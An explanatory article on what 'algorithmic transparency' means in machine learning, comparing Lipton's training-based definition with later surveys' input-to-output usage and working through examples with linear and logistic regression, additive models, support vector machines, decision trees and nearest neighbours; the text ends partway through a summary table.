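# Algorithmic transparency: whether a model's output can be fully explained mathematically to a user

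## What algorithmic transparency means and where it ranks

Algorithmic transparency is the requirement that a statistical or machine-learning model be, roughly, open to mathematical understanding. It usually appears with two other requirements, simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can carry out its whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if a person can state what every input, parameter and step means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defined all three, and later surveys cite it for the definitions.

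Many of those surveys no longer use the term as Lipton did. He was asking about training, the procedure that produces a model, while other authors ask how a finished model gets from an input to an output. One survey ranks algorithmic transparency as the least a transparent model can offer, and another ranks it as the most. The difference in meaning matters to someone who wants a credit score explained, because there may be a proof about how the lender's model was fitted but no formula for the score, or the reverse.

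### A model with one parameter

Most machine learning in practical use is supervised learning. As Lipton's 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes it, a learning algorithm takes in many pairs of inputs and outputs and returns a model, which then predicts the output for a new input. To automate a decision, people feed the prediction into a rule, as when a spam filter discards every message predicted to be spam with confidence above some threshold.

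Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how many minutes a delivery will take from its distance. The simplest model is

minutes = w × kilometres.

The number w is the model's only parameter, or weight, which is the name for a number inside a model that training sets. The firm has records of two deliveries: 1 km took 7 minutes and 3 km took 11. For any choice of w, the loss measures how badly the model fits those records. Squaring the two errors and adding them gives

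loss = (w − 7)² + (3w − 11)² = 10(w − 4)² + 10.

Training searches for the w with the lowest loss. A common method, gradient descent, starts at some value of w and repeatedly steps downhill, taking longer steps where the slope is steeper. If each step is 0.04 times the slope, a search that starts at w = 0 moves to 3.2, then 3.84, then 3.968. One that starts at w = 10 moves to 5.2, then 4.24, then 4.048. Each step removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 4, so the search approaches 4 from any starting point.

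This can be proved because of the shape of the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the parameters (also called the "error surface" or "loss landscape"). Here the surface is a parabola, which is convex, or bowl-shaped. Every local minimum of a convex surface is also a global minimum. Proving that the minimum is unique takes a further argument, because a convex surface can have a flat bottom.

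Now replace w with two parameters:

minutes = u × v × kilometres.

This is a neural network in miniature. Networks pass an input through several layers of weights, usually with a simple non-linear function between layers. The loss becomes 10(uv − 4)² + 10, which no longer has a single lowest point. Any pair of numbers whose product is 4 minimizes it, such as 1 and 4, 2 and 2, or −8 and −0.5. Where training ends up depends on where it starts. If it starts at u = v = 0, the slope is zero in every direction and gradient descent never moves, although the loss there is 170 and the best possible loss is 10. The second parameter complicates the mathematics of training but hardly changes the mathematics of the output, and a successfully trained version makes exactly the same predictions as the one-parameter model.

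### Lipton's three requirements

Lipton treated transparency as the opposite of being a black box. He distinguished it from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an output after the model has produced it. He then considered the transparency of the whole model, its parts and the training algorithm.

Simulatability is a property of the whole model, and it requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. How long is reasonable is a matter of opinion, but human capacity is limited enough that Lipton thought the disagreement could span only several orders of magnitude. He also noted that a large model may take little work to simulate. A decision tree, which is a branching sequence of questions, may have many branches, but any one prediction follows a single short path. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025),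 in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, give teachers the example of a hypothetical early-warning system that predicts whether a student will pass a physics exam from two measurements, knowledge of physics and knowledge of how to solve problems. A teacher could trace by hand how much each one counted.

Decomposability requires each part of a model to have a meaning. In a medical decision tree, for example, one node might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The inputs must have meanings too, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered features. Lipton was skeptical of the reassurance people take from readable weights. In a linear model that predicts flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The weight is readable in both cases,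 but a reader who took it as a fact about vaccines would be wrong in at least one of them.

In Lipton's scheme, algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning algorithm. For linear models, we understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new datasets. Lipton thought such a proof could be useful when a system retrains automatically on new data and no one checks each run. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning lacked this property. Its optimisation methods clearly worked, but nobody understood how or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Researchers have since proved guarantees for some very wide networks. Lipton also wrote that humans have none of the three forms of transparency.

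Lipton had tried out the idea a year earlier in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a post for the data-science news site KDnuggets. He suggested that someone who doesn't know how a particular model works might still understand the algorithm that produced it, and so might be able to determine whether the model was the best in its class or how well it would do on new examples. He also conceded, in a point mostly missing from the later literature, that demands for interpretability tend to come from outside the machine-learning community, and that in his experience those people usually want to know what is going on in the model rather than how the algorithm behaves. On that view, algorithmic transparency as first defined did little to answer users' questions.

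The training sense is still in use, in stricter and looser forms. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a loose form, which requires only knowing how the algorithm learns and what kinds of relationship it can pick up. For instance, one can explain that an image-recognition network learns edge detectors in its lowest layers, without knowing anything about the specific network that results or about any single prediction. By that standard, deep learning has some algorithmic transparency. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (Côté and Côté, 2026) uses the strict form, in which the learning algorithm must yield an optimal and unique solution.

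Their subject is close to the one Lipton had in mind. Insurers retrain their pricing models often because insurance contracts are short, yet Côté and Côté judge that none of the three requirements is adequate on its own for insurance. The courier example shows part of the difficulty. Adding a third delivery, 5 km in 34 minutes, raises the best w from 4 to 6. The solution is still unique, but every customer's estimate goes up by half. A guarantee that training finds the one best answer for each dataset doesn't limit how much that answer changes when the data change.

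What insurers need, in their view, is the exact contribution of each input to the price, and they propose a fourth requirement to secure it, functional transparency. A model meets it if its prediction has the form

prediction = g⁻¹( β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) ),

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ depends on a single input, each fⱼₖ depends on a pair, and g is a fixed function that converts between the sum and the scale of the prediction. They stop at pairs because a person can look at a plot of one or two inputs, while higher-order terms need abstract visual tools. The requirement makes no mention of training at all.

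### From the training procedure to the output

The best-known change of meaning comes from Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), whose *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* surveys about 400 works. They wanted a definition of explainability that depends on the audience, because whether an account is clear depends on who is listening. Their version of algorithmic transparency is therefore about the user's ability to understand how the model produces any given output from its input. The main constraint, they write, is that the model be "fully explorable by means of mathematical analysis and methods".

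The definition now includes a user and concerns how the model operates rather than how it is made, but the supporting example has not changed. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a linear model transparent because a user can understand its error surface and therefore tell what the model will do in any situation.

That inference confuses two different functions. The error surface shows how the loss varies with the parameters when the data are fixed, whereas the model's behaviour is how its output varies with the input when the parameters are fixed. The courier's parabola shows that training will settle on w = 4, but the prediction for a 20 km trip comes from multiplying 20 by 4. In the two-parameter version, the error surface has no single lowest point, yet the model's behaviour is as easy to understand as before.

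They make the same mistake about the models they exclude. They say deep networks fail because the loss landscape cannot be fully observed and training has to approximate a solution heuristically. This is Lipton's reason, and it concerns training. Once training has stopped, a network is a fixed calculation, however it was found. The difficulty of observing the loss landscape does not settle whether people can fully explore that calculation with mathematics.

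*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) follows the newer definition and gives a better example of it, the nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier finds the stored case most similar to the new one and copies its class. It qualifies as algorithmically transparent because the procedure is clear. It has almost no training in the ordinary sense, since it only stores the examples and has no loss surface to understand. Lipton's question therefore barely arises for this method, yet it has become the standard illustration of his term. Belle and Papantonis write that, generally, the only requirement is that the user can inspect the model through mathematical analysis. Neural networks fail this requirement too, and the reasons given are again that the loss function is hard to understand and the solution is approximate.

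By 2026 the newer sense was being used without reference to error surfaces. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and labelled each method with its main form of transparency. It defines a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. It gives that label to nearest neighbours and to naive Bayes, a classifier that combines the evidence from each input as if the inputs were independent within each class. It lists linear regression, Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency, under decomposability instead. Ten months later Côté and Côté were using the term for unique solutions. Neither usage has displaced the other, so readers need to know which definition a speaker is using before they can check a claim that a model "is algorithmically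 transparent".

### Which requirement is the strongest

Lipton does not arrange the forms of transparency in a hierarchy, although he introduces simulatability with the words "In the strictest sense", which suggests one. He says that choosing between linear models and deep networks often means trading algorithmic transparency against decomposability. Linear models have well-understood training, but to match a network's accuracy they often need inputs so heavily engineered that the inputs no longer mean much to anyone, whereas networks can work on raw or lightly processed data. Such a trade-off makes sense only if a model can have one property without the other.

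A model can be simulatable without having the other properties, so "strictest" should not be read to mean that simulatability implies them. The courier's two-parameter model is an example. Anyone can multiply three numbers in a few seconds, so it is simulatable. But its training has no unique solution, so it lacks algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense. It is also not properly decomposable, because the product uv is a number of minutes per kilometre, but u and v don't measure anything separately.

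Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rank three levels of transparency, with algorithmic transparency the lowest. They write that each class contains the ones before it, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. A summary table in their survey shows which of the three requirements each type of model meets and whether it needs post-hoc explanation. Linear and logistic regression models are simulatable when their inputs are readable and have few interactions. A model drops to decomposable when the inputs are still readable but there are too many to take in together, and to algorithmically transparent when the variables and interactions are "too complex to be analyzed without mathematical tools". Nearest neighbours, rule lists and several other types move down the ranking in much the same way. Neural networks, support vector machines (classifiers that look for the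 widest gap between two classes) and ensembles of many trees are marked as meeting none of the three requirements.

In that row, algorithmic transparency is what remains after a model has lost the other kinds of transparency, so it seems to be a fallback. This is hard to reconcile with the definition a few pages earlier, which was about the user's understanding and seems to describe an achievement. Most users cannot analyse a model at all if it can be analysed only with mathematical tools.

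*Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) is blunter, listing the three levels "from the least to the most transparent" with algorithmic transparency lowest. According to the paper, six types of model always have it: linear and logistic regression (counted as one), decision trees, nearest neighbours, rule-based learners, additive models and Bayesian models. These models rank higher if their variables are understandable and not too numerous. The two papers share several authors, so this is hardly independent support.

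The ranking fails between its top two levels, because a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. Suppose the software supplier removed the names of the two measurements in the early-warning system from Kieser and colleagues. The teacher would have a rule like "three times V1 plus twice V2; below 10, predict a fail", and could work it out in seconds without knowing what V1 and V2 measure. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could answer that they describe simulatability as something added to an already decomposable model, so a rule with unnamed measurements never counted. That preserves the order by definition, but it abandons the plain meaning of simulatability, which is that a person can run the model by hand.

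Their decision to rank algorithmic transparency lowest is easier to defend, as long as we use their own definition of it. If a calculation is short and clear enough for a person to do by hand, a mathematician can nearly always study it. This doesn't hold under Lipton's definition, as the example of the two-parameter courier shows.

Belle and Papantonis number the three levels instead of nesting them, with simulatability as "the first level", decomposability as the second and algorithmic transparency as the third. This numbering could mean that algorithmic transparency ranks highest or lowest. Lowest is more likely, because the phrase "the only requirement" suggests a low bar and their table closely follows the one in the earlier survey.

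In *Recent Advances in Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025) reverse the ranking. They list simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency in that order and state that each level encompasses the characteristics of the preceding one, which makes algorithmic transparency the strongest. The reversal probably comes from confusing two orders used by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who name algorithmic transparency first just before saying that each class contains its predecessors, but then define the three starting with simulatability. Applying the statement about predecessors to the order of the definitions reverses the ranking.

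Algorithmic transparency, in the input-to-output sense, does not include simulatability. For example, a nearest-neighbour malware detector might store a million programs, each labelled harmful or harmless. To judge a new program, it finds the most similar stored program and copies its label. This procedure is easy to explain, and Shokouhinejad and colleagues list nearest neighbours among the transparent models in their malware survey. But the detector is not simulatable, because no analyst would make a million comparisons by hand.

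Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2024) give another order in *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents*. They keep the training sense of algorithmic transparency and grant that the types of interpretability do not fall neatly into a hierarchy of explanation. Instead, they rank the types by how hard it is to build a system that has them, and place algorithmic transparency below decomposability. They leave out simulatability because they think complete decomposability subsumes it, which is the reverse of what Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold. A model that adds up five thousand clearly labelled inputs, each with a weight that someone can explain, counts against this view, because every part has a meaning but nobody could work through the whole model by hand.

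None of these rankings holds across the definitions in use. The three requirements are separate properties that often occur together in small models, which is probably why ranking them seemed natural. Any ranking would depend on what someone needs the model for, and Côté and Côté make the same point about insurance.

### The policy meaning of the term

In journalism, law and public administration, "algorithmic transparency" instead means disclosing that an organisation uses an algorithm and what goes into it. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska coined the phrase in this sense in 2016, the year of Lipton's paper, when writing about news media. The idea goes back to the automated credit scoring of the 1970s. The European Union's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency uses the phrase in this policy sense.

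Disclosure and mathematical openness are independent. The courier firm could announce on its website that a computer estimates delivery times from distance, without giving customers enough information to work out an estimate. Or it could disclose nothing, while its engineers used a formula simple enough for them to prove how it behaves. Credit scoring is a real example of transparency for the builder. Lipton cites a technical report from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which gives interpretability as a reason for choosing logistic regression. FICO's modellers benefit from that choice whether or not borrowers ever see the weights.

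### Four tests

The rival definitions contain four separate requirements. No single author lists them this way; the division is based on the points where the sources differ. All four apply to every case below.

1. *Open calculation.* Can someone write down every step from input to output and run it again? This is the sense in Billa and colleagues. The courier's formula passes. So does any network whose weights are available, however long the printout. A secret formula fails for everyone outside the firm.

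2. *Analysis over all inputs.* Can someone prove statements about the model for every input in a stated range? This is the most demanding way to take "fully explorable" and the talk of every situation a model may face, in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. For the courier with w = 4, a line of algebra proves that every trip of up to 10 km gets an estimate of at most 40 minutes, and that a longer trip never gets a shorter estimate. Rerunning a calculation, even thousands of times, gives only the outputs for the inputs one happened to try.

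3. *Training guarantee.* Can someone prove what the training procedure arrives at? This is Lipton's original requirement. The one-parameter courier passes it. The two-parameter courier does not pass without further conditions on where the search starts, although it passes the other mathematical tests as easily as its simpler twin.

4. *User's understanding.* Can the person who receives the output follow the explanation and use it? Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put the user into the definition, and their survey shows why mathematics alone may not satisfy it. Their table marks post-hoc explanation as "not needed" for linear and logistic regression, but in the text they allow that a non-expert audience may need it even there, mainly in the form of pictures. They cite work in which readers who got a model's results as probabilities estimated the outcomes correctly in 10% of cases, against 46%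 for readers who got them as natural frequencies, that is, as counts of the "so many people out of a hundred" kind. Using an explanation is a further step. Lipton, writing about European rules on automated decisions, argued that a useful explanation has to present clear reasoning that could turn out to be false, and has to offer some natural way to contest it and get the decision changed. A customer whose 3 km delivery comes with an estimate of 20 minutes can do that with the courier's formula: three times four is twelve, so either the distance on file is wrong or the firm has made a mistake.

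## Linear regression, support vector machines and decision trees

Linear regression is Lipton's own example of algorithmic transparency, and a page of algebra is enough to prove everything he asked for. The model is the courier's formula with a constant added, so that the line no longer has to pass through zero:

y = a + bx.

Linear regression can fit a line to the three observations (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), where each pair gives an input x and an outcome y. Least squares, the usual method, chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors.

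### A training guarantee, proved in full

Half the squared error has the same lowest point as the whole and gives tidier slopes, so let the loss be

L(a, b) = ½[(a + b − 2)² + (a + 2b − 3)² + (a + 3b − 5)²].

At the lowest point the surface is level in both directions. Setting the two slopes to zero gives

3a + 6b = 10
6a + 14b = 23,

and the solution is

a = (14 × 10 − 6 × 23) / 6 = 1/3
b = (3 × 23 − 6 × 10) / 6 = 1.5.

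The divisor, 6, is the determinant of the coefficients on the left, 3 × 14 − 6 × 6. Statisticians write those coefficients as X′X, where X holds the data, with a column of ones for the constant and a column for the input. If the determinant were 0, we could not divide by it, and the equations would have no single solution. Because it is not 0, the surface is level at exactly one point.

A level point could still be a peak or a saddle, and convexity rules that out. Suppose we walk across the surface in a straight line, changing a by p and b by q with each step. The curvature along the way is

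(p + q)² + (p + 2q)² + (p + 3q)².

A sum of squares is never negative, so the surface never curves downward, which makes it convex. The sum is zero only if all three brackets are zero, which requires p = q = 0. The bowl therefore has no flat direction and only one lowest point. This argument does not use the outcomes 2, 3 and 5, so it also covers datasets nobody has seen yet, with any outcomes and any inputs for which the determinant is not zero.

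Nobody needs gradient descent to fit a line, since the formula gives the answer directly, but the example shows what a convergence proof depends on. The bowl is steep along one axis and shallow along the other, with curvatures of about 16.6 and 0.36 (the eigenvalues of X′X). Each step multiplies the remaining distance along an axis by

1 − step size × curvature.

The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the step size must be below 2/16.6, or about 0.12. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero, b moves to 2.3, then 0.78, then 1.80, and reaches 1.497 after a hundred steps. The later steps make slow progress because each removes less than 4% of the remaining distance along the shallow axis. With a step size of 0.13, b moves to 2.99, −0.48, 3.57 and −1.12, and the swings keep growing. The loss is convex in both runs, so convexity alone does not guarantee that training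 converges.

The fitted line passes the other mathematical tests without any of this. Anyone can compute ⅓ + 1.5x, and for every x between 0 and 10 the output lies between ⅓ and 15⅓.

### When the solution is not unique, or does not exist

Suppose the courier firm records every distance twice, once from a map and once from the van's odometer, and the two columns agree in all three records. The model becomes y = a + bx + cz, where z is the duplicate distance. The determinant is now 0, and the bowl becomes a valley with a level floor. Any b and c that add up to 1.5 fit equally well, such as 1.5 and 0, 0 and 1.5, or 10 and −8.5.

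These solutions make the same predictions as long as the two columns agree. If the map later gives 4 km for a trip and the odometer gives 5, the three solutions predict 6.33, 7.83 and −2.17. A customer's estimate would then depend on which solution the software happened to return.

We can still prove where training ends up, given the starting point. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) notes that for least-squares problems with too many parameters, gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that solution is b = c = 0.75. Starting at b = 10 and c = 0 leads instead to b = 5.75 and c = −4.25, because both weights receive the same correction at every step and the difference between them stays at 10.

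A near-duplicate input can do more harm than an exact duplicate, which is easy to detect, because the proof that the solution is unique still holds. If the odometer reads 3.1 on the third trip instead of 3, the only least-squares solution is b = −9 and c = 10. If it reads 2.9, the only solution is b = 11 and c = −10. This example is extreme, with as many parameters as records, but the mechanism is the same in larger datasets with nearly duplicate inputs.

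Logistic regression can fail in another way. It converts a weighted sum into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

and lenders use it to estimate the chance that a borrower will repay. Its usual loss is strictly convex, so a finite solution, if there is one, must be unique, as *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) points out. (That needs the proviso about duplicated inputs too.) There is no finite solution if the data are linearly separable, meaning that a straight boundary puts every "yes" on one side and every "no" on the other.

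An example with two cases shows that the loss has no minimum at finite weights when the data can be separated. If x = −1 is a "no", x = 1 is a "yes", and the model has a single weight w and no constant, the loss is 2 log(1 + e^−w). This is 0.63 at w = 1, 0.013 at w = 5 and 0.00009 at w = 10, and it approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it. Soudry and colleagues prove the general case. Moving the weights in the direction of any set that separates the data improves the fit to every case, so the slope of the loss in that direction is a sum of negative numbers and cannot be zero at any finite point.

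Their main theorem is that the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, but the direction of the weights converges, and that direction fixes the boundary between "yes" and "no". The convergence is very slow, and other training methods, such as the popular ADAM, may lead to a different boundary. The probabilities never settle, so they depend on when training stops. In the two-case example, the model predicts "yes" for a new person with x = 0.5 at every stage, but the probability it gives is 62% at w = 1, 92% at w = 5 and 99% at w = 10.

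The standard remedy is to add a penalty for large weights, which restores a unique solution. With a penalty of 0.01w², the solution is about w = 3.4 and the model gives the new person 84%. With 0.001w², it is about 5.2 and the same person gets 93%. Each solution is provably unique for its penalty, but the modeller chooses which penalty to use.

### A proved solution can still mislead about meaning

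Lipton warns that the weight on flu vaccination can change sign depending on the other inputs chosen. This can happen even when every condition for uniqueness is met. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data cover 100 old people and 100 young people, and that 80 of the old but only 20 of the young are vaccinated. Among the old, 40% of the unvaccinated and 30% of the vaccinated catch flu. Among the young, 15% of the unvaccinated and 5% of the vaccinated catch it.

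Within each age group, vaccinated people have a risk of illness 10 percentage points lower than unvaccinated people, so a linear model that includes age gives vaccination a weight of −10 points. A model without age compares all vaccinated people, 25% of whom fall ill, with all unvaccinated people, 20% of whom do, and gives vaccination a weight of +5 points. Each weight is the unique least-squares solution for its model and correctly describes the data that model was given, but the second would badly mislead someone deciding whether to get vaccinated.

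Leaving an input out of a linear regression can change the other inputs' weights only if the missing input is related to those inputs. In logistic regression, the weights can change even if the inputs are unrelated, as Mood explained in *Logistic Regression* (2010). Logistic regression weights are usually read as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not.

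Suppose beginners and advanced students are equally likely to attend a revision course. Among beginners, 50% of those who attend pass, compared with 10% of those who don't. Among advanced students, the pass rates are 90% and 50%. The odds ratio is 9 in both groups. If the groups are the same size and a logistic regression leaves out which group a student belongs to, the pass rates become 70% and 30%, and the odds ratio falls to 5.4. The model's weight for attendance therefore shrinks, even though attendance is unrelated to group and the difference in pass rates is 40 percentage points within each group and overall.

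Mood concluded that one cannot straightforwardly compare odds ratios across groups, samples, points in time or models with different inputs. Buis (2015), in the talk *Logistic regression*, replied that researchers often can. Both positions are reasonable in the example, where 9 is the right ratio for a student whose group is known and 5.4 is right for a student about whom nothing else is known. It would be a mistake to take the drop as evidence that the course had become less effective. By the time of Mood's 2017 paper, researchers had widely changed how they report such results. A lender that adds an input to its model could make the same kind of mistake, because the weights on the old inputs can change even if nothing about those inputs has.

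Additive models replace each coefficient with a curve, so the prediction is a sum of functions of one input each. Côté and Côté recommend a version to insurers because it shows what each input contributes to a price. But Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) argue in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that the data may not determine these contributions. In the simplest case, adding 5 to the curve for distance and subtracting 5 from the curve for weight leaves every prediction unchanged. Requiring each curve to average zero prevents this.

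Related inputs are harder to deal with. If a function of one input nearly equals a function of another, a modeller can add a multiple of the first function to one curve and subtract the same multiple of the second from the other, with little effect on the predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three inputs, X₁, X₅ and X₆, plus noise. A fourth input, X₃, had no direct effect, but X₅ was its square plus a little noise. They trained additive models whose curves were small neural networks. The noise in the outcome would alone produce an average error of 0.5. The error was 0.528 with the three correct inputs and 0.539 with X₃ in place of X₅, a gap about the size of the variation between training runs. Accuracy alone could not show which model had the right explanation.

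One proposed remedy penalises correlation between the curves. If two inputs are identical, the penalised model uses only one, chosen arbitrarily. In another artificial example, with two strongly related inputs, the penalty reduced the correlation, but the curves still depended on each other non-linearly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single well-determined model may be enough for automating a decision, where predictability matters most. For insight into the data, they prefer to show experts several models that fit about equally well. An insured person's situation falls between these two cases. The curves show exactly how this model arrived at the price, but an equally accurate model might have produced the same price from different contributions.

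### Support vector machines

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest gap, have none of the three forms of transparency. Their claim that these models lack algorithmic transparency is hard to defend in either sense of the term.

Suppose a malware detector gives each program a suspicion score, and two harmless programs score 1 and 2 while two harmful ones score 4 and 6. The machine computes wx + b. It must give at least 1 for every harmful program and at most −1 for every harmless one, and among the values that manage this, training picks the smallest w². The programs nearest the boundary require

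4w + b ≥ 1 and 2w + b ≤ −1.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives 2w ≥ 2, so the smallest possible w is 1, and b must then be −3. The boundary is at a score of 3, halfway between the programs that score 2 and 4, which are the support vectors. The program that scores 6 could score 60 without changing the boundary.

Training a support vector machine with more inputs still means minimising a sum of squares subject to linear constraints. This problem is convex and has at most one solution for the weights. If no boundary separates the classes, the standard version adds a penalty for each violated constraint and remains convex. By Lipton's definition, a support vector machine is about as algorithmically transparent as linear regression. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues exclude deep networks from algorithmically transparent models because nobody can fully observe their loss landscape,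 but this reason does not apply to support vector machines.

A linear support vector machine calculates its output as logistic regression does, by adding up weighted inputs and checking which side of a threshold the total falls on. On separable data, logistic regression with a vanishingly small penalty has the same boundary as the support vector machine, according to *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for gradient descent without a penalty, if the model has no constant term. A scheme that classifies logistic regression as transparent and the support vector machine as opaque can therefore assign both labels to the same boundary.

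The exclusion makes more sense for machines with curved boundaries. These compare a new case x with the support vectors xₙ through a similarity function K, called a kernel:

score(x) = Σ αₙyₙK(xₙ, x) + b,

where yₙ is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and training sets the weights αₙ. A common kernel equals 1 for identical cases and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Training is still convex. But there may be thousands of support vectors, so nobody could do the sum by hand, and αₙ is the weight of a past case, which says little about any one input. Such a machine is neither simulatable nor decomposable in practice.

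Analyzing the model over all inputs gets harder too. Because K is at most 1, the score can never exceed b plus the sum of the positive weights, but this bound is usually too loose to be useful. Giving the formula to a user is also a practical problem because the support vectors are records from the training data. A bank that published its formula would be publishing some of its customers' files.

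### Decision trees

Nearly everyone calls decision trees transparent, and Billa and colleagues classify them under simulatability, but the usual method of growing them is not guaranteed to find the best tree.

That usual way is greedy. At each point, the algorithm tries every available question and keeps the one that best separates the classes right away, without considering what later questions could do. A standard measure is entropy, which for a group with a share p of failures is

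H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 for an even mixture of two classes and 0 for a group with only one class. The algorithm picks the question that lowers the average entropy most.

Suppose the courier wants to predict which deliveries will fail, using eight past deliveries, two for each combination of weekday or weekend and home or business address. The home deliveries failed on weekdays, when people were out, and the business deliveries failed at weekends. The courier also knows whether each parcel needed a signature, which was true of three of the four failures and one of the four successes.

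Splitting by day or by address leaves an even mixture on both sides. Splitting by signature lowers the entropy from 1 to 0.81, so the greedy algorithm splits by signature first. If the tree can have only two levels, it will then get two of the eight deliveries wrong whichever split it makes second. A tree that splits by day and then by address gets all eight right.

The loss is usually smaller on real data. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones by 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 10 on some datasets.

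There may be too many possible trees to search for the best one. *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) is the standard reference for this difficulty. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and such a method would solve all the other NP-complete problems too.

*Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* (Adler and Heeringa, 2005) studies how to identify each of n items with as few tests as possible on average, so that every item ends up on its own leaf. A greedy method provably builds a tree whose average number of tests is at most ln(n) + 1 times the best possible, or about eight times for a thousand items. People often cite this result for trees that classify data, which is a different task.

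Finding the smallest tree that correctly classifies labelled examples is a separate problem, and it is harder to approximate. Adler and Heeringa cite a proof that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a tree whose size is within any fixed power of the smallest tree's size. Andres, Irmai and colleagues (2023) prove directly that learning a tree from labelled data is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) in *Machine Learning I*, a lecture course at TU Dresden. So the conclusion people draw from Hyafil and Rivest is correct, but it needs a different proof.

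A hardness result of this kind concerns the worst case, and software can still find provably optimal trees for many actual datasets. The usual objective is to minimize a score, the share of errors plus a penalty λ for each leaf, which keeps the tree small. With λ = 0.05, the perfect courier tree has four leaves and a score of 0.20. If a tree of at most two levels starts with the signature, each half contains one misfit, and a further split adds a leaf without removing an error, so no such tree can score below 0.35. The search can discard all of these trees without examining each one. This method, called branch and bound, tracks the lowest score each partial tree could still reach and stops when no remaining candidate can beat the best tree found.

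Proving that a tree is optimal can take a lot of computing. In the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, optimal trees were much smaller than greedy ones but took up to a hundred times as long to train. According to Babbar and colleagues, exact methods can handle tens of inputs and shallow trees but have difficulty with hundreds of inputs. Their own algorithm searches exhaustively near the top of the tree and greedily near the bottom, where they found that greedy choices do little harm. It runs over a hundred times faster than the exact methods, with a negligible loss of performance, but guarantees only that its tree does at least as well on the training data as a purely greedy tree grown under the same constraints. Researchers are still working on exact methods, as in *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026).

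For the training test, Lipton asked whether an algorithm converges and whether it produces a unique solution. The greedy tree algorithm does both, since it stops after finitely many splits and, given a rule for breaking ties, always returns the same tree. It fails the stricter version in Côté and Côté, who also require the solution to be optimal. An optimal search can fail that version too, because the best tree may not be unique. For example, the courier could split by address before day and get a tree that is just as small and accurate.

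None of this affects what can be proved about a finished tree. A tree divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, one per leaf, and gives the same answer throughout each region. Checking a single leaf is enough to prove that the courier's tree never predicts failure for a home delivery at the weekend. A computer can run the same kind of check on a tree with thousands of leaves, whether a greedy or an exact method produced it. Optimal training helps the customer only indirectly, by producing smaller trees. Babbar and colleagues cite research in which people better understood trees with fewer leaves.

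### Nearest neighbours

Training a nearest-neighbour classifier only means storing the examples, so there is almost nothing to prove about it. A common version takes a vote among the k nearest cases, and someone has to choose k. Billa and colleagues used software to try values of k from 3 up to 100, or up to a fifth of the sample if that was smaller.

It is possible to prove how a nearest-neighbour classifier behaves, at least around a given case. Suppose the nearest stored program to a new one is harmless and lies at distance 2, and the nearest harmful program lies at distance 6. If someone alters the new program by less than 2, its distance to the harmless one stays below 4 and its distance to every harmful one stays above 4, so the label cannot change. In general, a change smaller than half the difference between the two distances cannot change the label. Mapping the regions for each label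 across all possible programs is much harder when there are a million stored cases and many input variables.

The measure of distance matters most in this method, and a person chooses it before any data arrive. Suppose the courier compares a new delivery of 5 km and 2 kg with two old ones, the first of 6 km and 2 kg and the second of 5 km and 4 kg. In kilometres and kilograms, the first is nearer, at a distance of 1 against 2. If the firm uses metres instead of kilometres, the first is 1,000 units away and the second is still 2, so the second becomes the neighbour. A training guarantee would not reveal this, and a customer told only that "the most similar past delivery was late" could not tell that which delivery counted as most similar depended on the units.

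The table shows the results of the first three tests for each model, assuming the person checking has the whole model, including any stored cases.

| Model | Open calculation | Analysis over all inputs | Training guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, no redundant inputs | Yes | Yes, by simple algebra | Yes, one solution with an exact formula |
| Linear regression, duplicated input | Yes | Yes | Partial: lowest loss, but the weights depend on the starting point |
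| Logistic regression, classes overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no input is redundant |
| Logistic regression, separable classes | Yes | Yes | Partial: the boundary converges, the probabilities do not |
| Additive model | Yes | Yes, curve by curve | Varies with the type of curve; related inputs can leave contributions undetermined |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
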